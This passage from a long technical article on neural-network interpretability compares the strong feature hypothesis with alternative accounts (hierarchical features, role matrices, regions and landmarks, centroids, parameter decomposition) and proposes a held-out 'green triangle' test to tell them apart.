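| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures cover all layers together. In Gemma 3, the number of pairs among the needed neurons rises from about 100 million to 41 billion. This makes the combinations Nanda worries about much harder to check, even if every neuron has a clear label.

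Part of the rise may come from the measure, which allows the loss to increase by 2.9%. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller increase. If the loss is 3 in a small model and 2 in a large one, the allowed increase falls from 0.087 to 0.058. A difference of this size seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire tested. Goodfire had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but had left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

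The router can also make neurons look selective. If an expert receives mostly one kind of token, its neurons can't respond to much else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the same tokens by similarity instead of by the router's choices, and neurons measured within those groups looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

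None of these measurements tests whether 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study for that.

### What neurons leave open about directions

Cammarata's argument removes one reason for using sparse autoencoders but keeps much of the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, a model is still a collection of units that people can mostly label, but the units are neurons and their labels are looser.

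The existence of interpretable neurons doesn't support the claim that every feature has its own direction. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 has a clear meaning, but the angle of the curve is a variable represented across the whole family of detectors. A model could likewise have a readable neuron for each day of the week and still compute with a circle that no single neuron represents, because neurons can each cover part of a curve, just as the atoms of a sparse autoencoder do.

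Even if individual neurons were readable, the residual stream, where language models are most short of room, would still have the kind of superposition that Elhage and colleagues described. A single MLP block typically has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and every block adds to the same stream, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, whatever each neuron means.

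Treating neurons as the units of meaning has an advantage over learning a dictionary, which requires estimating both the directions and their strengths. The model's weights already contain each neuron's output vector, and a researcher can record how active each neuron is instead of inferring it from the sum of the neurons' outputs.

A list of labelled neurons still covers only part of the residual stream, which also contains the token's starting vector and everything the attention heads add. Attention heads don't have neurons. A head copies a mixture of information from earlier tokens, and its output can vary in many directions at once, so it has no single fixed vector to label. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers in a sum to the last token before any MLP block combines them, so even if every neuron were correctly labelled, we would need a separate account of what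 those heads carry.

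## Other accounts of feature structure and what each predicts

Each remaining alternative to the strong feature hypothesis starts from something that a list of atoms or neurons leaves out, such as which concepts depend on others, which object a property belongs to, or how far one can push an activation before it stops making sense. Most change the equation for an activation, but one starts from the network's weights.

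### Features in a hierarchy

The theory of superposition suggests that all of a model's directions should be nearly at right angles to one another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, loosen this for concepts that form a tree, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat" below it. Directions on different levels are orthogonal, but directions on the same level can overlap by any amount:

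$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on different levels}$$

An activation is still a sum of directions, but the overlaps make it harder to read. Suppose the direction for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), so "dog" and "cat" overlap by 0.6. A dog's activation might be (1.5, 1, 0). An ordinary encoder computes all its readings at once and gets 1.5 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". A threshold of 0.6 would remove the false "cat" reading, but it would also remove any real "cat" reading below 0.6.

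Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, finds one atom at a time. It takes the dot product of every atom with the part of the activation it hasn't explained yet, called the residual r. It picks the atom j with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$$

| Step | Residual | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Cat" | Choice |
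|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | "Animal" |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | "Dog" |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

The false cat signal disappears once the algorithm subtracts the dog feature. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so the algorithm can find features that no single linear readout of the original activation would reveal.

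Costa and colleagues built the algorithm into an autoencoder and trained the autoencoder's atoms for use with it. Engels and colleagues had gained little from a similar search, but they had used the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder without retraining them.

The first test used an artificial tree with 11 features on the upper level, three of which had three children each. A ReLU autoencoder and one that limits the number of active atoms both showed absorption, with parent and child directions mixed together. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct each activation from the first part of its list of atoms as well as from the whole list, sometimes avoided absorption but made sibling directions point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the whole tree when the overlap between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.9, it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity between siblings.

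This is a clear success on data that suit the method. The tree had 20 features in 20 dimensions, so it didn't test superposition. The other autoencoders had to meet a sparsity target, while matching pursuit could continue until the residual was small, so merging features would have helped it less. Choosing atoms one by one doesn't by itself prevent merging. If a dictionary contained a blue-square atom, matching pursuit would choose it first for a blue square, because its dot product with the input is 1.41, while those of "blue" and "square" are 1.

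In four vision models, Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit explained more variance than ordinary autoencoders with the same number of active atoms. In models that place images and captions in one space, it also produced many more atoms that respond to both. Ordinary autoencoders may therefore cause some of the splitting between pictures and text, such as the two baseball directions. But a step-by-step encoder is more flexible in general, so its better reconstruction doesn't show that the features form a tree.

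The results for language models are preliminary. Earlier evidence suggests that these models put levels of a hierarchy at right angles, for example that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly orthogonal to "animal". But Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so a small overlap is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

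### Concepts in different roles

A plain sum of feature directions doesn't record how the features are related. The directions for red, square, blue and circle add up to the same vector whether the square is red and the circle blue or the square is blue and the circle red. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* makes the same point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

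A network could solve this by giving each role its own matrix. If x describes the first object and y the second, it can store the pair as

$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping the objects now changes the result. If A and B are random rotations, the direction for "red" in the first role will be nearly orthogonal to the direction for "red" in the second, so a later layer can extract each separately. Attention heads do something similar, since each one multiplies the information it copies by a matrix.

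An autoencoder trained on such activations would learn a separate atom for each concept in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. With 10,000 concepts and two roles, the dictionary would contain 20,000 atoms, and it would not show that one matrix connects the two halves.

Echo features could also explain why a direction that predicts a model's behaviour well can be bad at changing it. Suppose v is the direction for toxic content in the current word, and an attention layer adds Av when the previous word was toxic. The last word of a prompt is usually a harmless one such as "the", so a probe trained on last words will learn Av. If the model's next word depends nine times as much on v as on Av, subtracting Av will hardly make the output less toxic, even if the probe is accurate.

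Role matrices are compatible with the view that every feature has a direction, provided that "toxicity in the previous word" counts as a feature. Other ways of binding concepts fit that view less well. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that some language models use matching tags to mark words that belong together. In a sentence about a red square and a blue circle, "red" and "square" would get one tag and "blue" and "circle" another. The tags could differ in every text, because only the match matters. A sparse autoencoder might then find no consistent direction, and if it did find one, the texts that activate it could have nothing in common.

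A network could also represent a pair by the products of the entries of x and y, compressed into fewer dimensions. Each ordered pair would then get its own direction, so 100 concepts would give 10,000 possible directions. A dictionary might have atoms for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not for "inspiring architecture", because the combination is too rare in its training data. *Towards Monosemanticity* found atoms that resemble directions for pairs, with one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry. However, ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern.

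Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They report that a search for product-based binding in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found little evidence of it, while recurrent networks showed some signs. For echo features, they suggest looking for a single matrix that turns many atoms into their duplicates. A convincing test would fit the matrix to half of the pairs and check it on the other half, since a large matrix can fit almost any small set of pairs.

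### Regions and landmarks

If a feature is a direction, adding more of it should always make the feature stronger, because a direction has no endpoint. If meaning instead depends on closeness to a centre, the feature is strongest at the centre and weakens as the activation is pushed past it. Suppose the centre for some concept is (3, 0) and an activation starts at (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) moves it to the centre, but adding (9, 0) moves it to (10, 0), which is further from the centre than where it started.

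The difference is smaller than it looks, because the squared distance from an activation x to a centre μ is

$$\|x - \mu\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,\mu \cdot x + \|\mu\|^2$$

If all activations have the same length, an activation's distance from a centre μ depends only on its dot product with μ, so closeness to the centre can be measured along one direction. Transformers rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before each layer uses it. If a concept has a single centre, later layers could therefore treat the region around it as a direction.

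Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a richer model, in which each region has a centre and a few directions of its own:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and z gives the position along them. Rotating the ten directions among themselves would give the same reconstruction, so only the space they span has a definite meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations. One region in Llama covered films, and the directions inside it separated genres. Another covered the word "National" in different contexts.

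Using more regions made them narrower in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Concepts such as emotions took up several neighbouring regions. Counting regions is therefore no better a way to count concepts than counting the atoms that tile a curve.

Steering towards a region's centre usually worked better than steering with an autoencoder atom, typically scoring about twice as high on a measure of coherence and fit with the concept. The method replaces x with a mixture of x and the centre:

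$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

This can't overshoot the centre and, unlike adding an atom, it also removes part of the original activation. That removal could explain the better results, so they don't show that the model itself works with regions.

Another weak point is that an activation usually represents several things at once. If it belongs mainly to one region, that region's directions must describe everything else about it, such as the language, the mood and the topic. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, avoid this by adding up positions in several regions. In their model, the activation for part of a picture might combine a position among animals, one among colours and one among textures:

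$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 \text{ for each } i$$

S is the small set of groups in use, a_ij is a landmark such as "rabbit" or "brown", and the weights w_ij in each group add up to 1. For example, a colour can be half red and half blue, but it can't be more than fully blue.

This idea comes partly from attention. The output of one attention head is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads together. The equation therefore describes the output of an attention layer exactly. But those vectors come from the tokens in one particular input, so the argument doesn't show that different inputs share the same landmarks.

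Fel and colleagues tested the idea on DINOv2, a vision model. Straight lines between activations quickly left the areas where real activations lie, whereas paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to them. Ten landmarks per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as an autoencoder with 32,000 atoms, but the landmarks could differ for each image, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images. DINOv2's training also compares activations with a fixed set of prototypes, which would favour landmarks even if language models don't have them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

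They also prove that activations from one layer generally can't determine the groups, because one shape can be the sum of different sets of smaller shapes. Attention weights and earlier layers might supply the missing information.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "centroid" in a different sense. Near any input, a ReLU network computes a fixed linear function plus an offset. The centroid summarises that function by adding up how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. In this account, features are directions among these centroids.

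For example, a layer might have two neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b). At the input (2, 1), both neurons are active. Increasing a raises both outputs, while increasing b raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the centroid is (2, 0). At (1, 2), only the first neuron is active, and the centroid is (1, 1). The centroid therefore describes how the layer's outputs change with its input, which an activation alone doesn't.

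Walker and colleagues report that centroids were less likely than activations to reveal features that an image classifier ignored. In vision models, autoencoders trained on centroids also gave sparser dictionaries that were more useful for other tasks. However, adding up the outputs can hide dependencies. In the example, both neurons depend on b at (2, 1), but their effects cancel, so the centroid contains a zero. This account also still treats features as linear directions, only in a different space.

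### Starting from the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights and lets the features follow from what those mechanisms read and write. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split all the weights into components that should meet three conditions:

- Faithful: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimal: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
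- Simple: each component is as simple as possible.

Consider a layer that doubles the first number in its input and copies the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 0), removing the second component doesn't change the output. One could also split the matrix into two identical halves, but then every input would need both. The third condition rules out the trivial solution of a single component containing the whole network, which would be faithful and would be the only component any input needed.

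Once the components are known, finding the features takes little extra work. The first component reads only the direction (1, 0), so that direction matters to the layer whether or not the texts that activate it have anything in common. A feature that acts as a loop counter would therefore be no harder to find than one that represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

The method also discourages separate components for combinations more than a dictionary does. An autoencoder can add a blue-square atom and keep all its other atoms, but components have to add up to the network's actual weights. Suppose someone splits the weights for three colours and three shapes into nine components, one for each colour-shape pair, each with a third of the weights for its colour and a third of those for its shape. A blue square would then need five components, the three that contain blue and the two others that contain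 square. With one component for each colour and one for each shape, it would need only two.

The original method used a lot of memory, since storing 1,000 components took as much space as storing 1,000 copies of the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a replacement designed to remove this problem and several others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) presented adversarial parameter decomposition, which looks for components that are necessary and sufficient for a language model's output on each input.

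Redundancy makes that aim difficult, because if two components do the same job, the network can lose either one without any effect, so neither looks necessary alone. The approach still relies on sparsity, because it assumes that each input needs only a small part of the network. A decomposition into mechanisms also may not identify a goal. For Robot 2, which has a stored response for each square, it might produce three rules: step right, step up in the last column, and stop in the corner. These rules are much shorter than the 25 responses, but someone would still have to infer the target.

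### The predictions side by side

The table compares the four accounts above with four from earlier sections. A dagger marks predictions that researchers have tested at least partly in real networks, whether or not the results supported them.

| Account | Wider dictionary | Another random seed | Changing one atom | What is left in the error | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature hypothesis | Finds missing features, then stops finding more† | Same atoms† | Changes one understandable thing† | Nothing the model uses, once the dictionary is complete† | Sum of familiar atoms |
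| Hierarchy | Specific atoms absorb general ones† | Same tree, if the encoder suits it | Changes one level | Features that show up only after subtracting others | Sum, if the concepts are on separate branches |
| Roles | Duplicates of each concept, and more pairs | Same duplicates, linked by the same matrix | Changes a concept in one role | Rare pairs and arbitrary tags | Sum with role matrices, new direction with products |
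| Regions | Smaller regions† | Borders move, but neighbourhoods stay | Effect peaks near a centre | Position within a region | Between known regions, or a sum of landmarks |
| Weights | More atoms, same mechanisms | Atoms may differ, but mechanisms stay | Depends on which mechanisms read it | Anything mechanisms read that no atom covers | Familiar mechanisms working together |
| Manifolds | Finer tiling† | Different atoms, same curves† | Pushes the activation off the curve† | Curves that add little variance | Sum of points on familiar curves |
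| Neurons | Neurons stay the same | Neurons stay the same | One main effect per neuron† | Nothing in an MLP block, but attention output elsewhere | Familiar neurons active together |
| Tacit computation | More variables, but no rule | No definite prediction | Changes a step, not the rule | Possibly nothing | Old rules handle new cases |

For regions, a wider dictionary means fitting more regions. The width and seed columns cover new dictionaries for the same network, so the neurons stay the same. Retraining the network would be a different test.

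The strong feature hypothesis makes the most definite predictions, and several have failed in current dictionaries. Dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different atoms, and the reconstruction error still affects the model's output. Imperfect training could explain both of these failures. The manifold account's predictions about consistency across seeds have held up better, at least for the curves that Bhalla and colleagues chose to compare.

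Absorption is common in real dictionaries, but it's poor evidence for a special hierarchical geometry, because it also happens with ordinary orthogonal features.

Steering at different strengths looks like a good way to separate regions from directions, but the rescaling in transformers complicates it. Suppose the rest of an activation has length 1 and a researcher adds a direction orthogonal to it at strength s. After rescaling to length 1, the reading along that direction is

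$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

This gives 0.71 at strength 1, 0.95 at strength 3 and 0.995 at strength 10, while the rest of the activation shrinks from 0.71 to 0.10. We would therefore expect an ordinary direction to also produce an effect that levels off, or output that becomes incoherent at high strength. A better test would rescale every steered activation to the same length and compare points on the way to a proposed centre with points beyond it.

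### Which accounts can be true together

Many of these accounts conflict less than they appear to. Costa and colleagues still write every activation as a sum of directions, so their hierarchy is compatible with the strong linear representation hypothesis. It conflicts only with the further assumption that an encoder can read every direction independently. Role matrices are compatible in the same way, though a catalogue would be longer and many of its atoms would have labels that refer to a role.

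The landmark account is also close to the manifold account. Both add up one point from each of a few shapes, which are curved in Bhalla and colleagues' equation and flat-sided in Fel and colleagues' account. With enough landmarks, a flat-sided shape can approximate the area around a curve, but it also contains points inside the curve. For the days of the week, the two accounts therefore differ on whether a point near the centre of the circle is a normal activation.

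Parameter decomposition could succeed whichever of these shapes a network uses, because it describes the steps between activations. Tacit computation could also occur with any of them, because it is a claim about what a complete list of variables would leave out. A network could also combine these structures, with individual neurons each covering part of a curve and attention binding the results to roles.

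These accounts conflict with the strong feature hypothesis only in specific cases. A variable that needs two directions together contradicts the hypothesis's linearity claim, and GPT-J's helix is probably an example. Arbitrary tags contradict the monosemanticity assumption if their meaning changes from one text to the next. A region contradicts the hypothesis only if later layers treat points beyond its centre differently from points at the centre, after allowing for rescaling.

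### The missing green triangle

New combinations provide a test that doesn't depend on labels. In the coloured shapes example, an experimenter could leave green triangles out of the dictionary's training data, the model's training data, or both.

Leaving green triangles out of only the dictionary's training data tests the dictionary. Separate colour and shape atoms can still reconstruct a green triangle, but atoms for the other eight combinations cannot. With one active atom, such as green square, they leave 75% of the activation's squared length unexplained. With two, such as green square and red triangle, they leave 50%, and with any number they still leave a third. Negative coefficients would make the reconstruction exact, since green square plus red triangle minus red square equals green triangle, but ReLU rules them out.

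Leaving green triangles out of the model's own training data says more about the model. Let h be its activation for a shape at some layer. If colour and shape each add a fixed vector, then

$$h(\text{green triangle}) = h(\text{green square}) + h(\text{red triangle}) - h(\text{red square})$$

The experimenter can calculate the right-hand side before showing the model a green triangle. The accounts then make these predictions:

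- **Strong feature hypothesis:** the equation holds, and replacing the green direction with the red one changes only the colour.
- **Hierarchy:** the equation holds if colour and shape are separate branches. If each shape has its own coloured versions below it, the model has no direction for a green triangle, and only "triangle" is familiar.
- **Roles:** the equation holds if the model uses one matrix for colour and another for shape. It fails if the model represents pairs by products.
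- **Regions:** with one centre per combination, the new activation has no region of its own. In the simplest geometry, it is equally far from green squares, green circles, red triangles and blue triangles. With separate landmarks for colours and shapes, the equation holds.
- **Manifolds:** the equation holds for a point on a curve of hues plus a shape. The model should also be able to combine a new hue between green and blue with a familiar shape.
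- **Neurons:** neurons for green and for triangles are active together. If neurons stand for whole combinations, several of them respond partly.
- **Weights:** the components that handle green in squares and triangles in red are enough to process the new shape.
- **Tacit computation:** the model may name the shape correctly whether or not the equation holds.

The prediction for products follows from the equation. If P is the fixed map that compresses the products, the left side minus the right side is

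$$P\big((\text{green} - \text{red})(\text{triangle} - \text{square})^\top\big)$$

which is generally not zero. Product binding can therefore handle the new combination perfectly well and still fail the test for a sum.

Scenes with two objects would further distinguish the accounts. A green triangle next to a red square has the same four properties as a green square next to a red triangle. If one activation represents the whole scene, adding one vector per property gives the same result for both, so a model that distinguishes them must also represent which properties belong together.

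Evidence from related tests weakly favours sums. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that representations combined attributes such as gender, age and occupation more additively than one would expect if the attributes were shuffled. But even a model that adds attributes only approximately could pass that test.

The model's answers would help interpret a failure of the equation. If the equation failed and the model couldn't name the green triangle, the model might not have learned to separate colour from shape. If the model named the green triangle correctly but the equation failed by much more than it does for familiar combinations, that layer wouldn't represent the green triangle as a simple sum of colour and shape. The experimenter should also repeat the test at other layers, because a later layer can separate features that are still combined at an earlier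 one.
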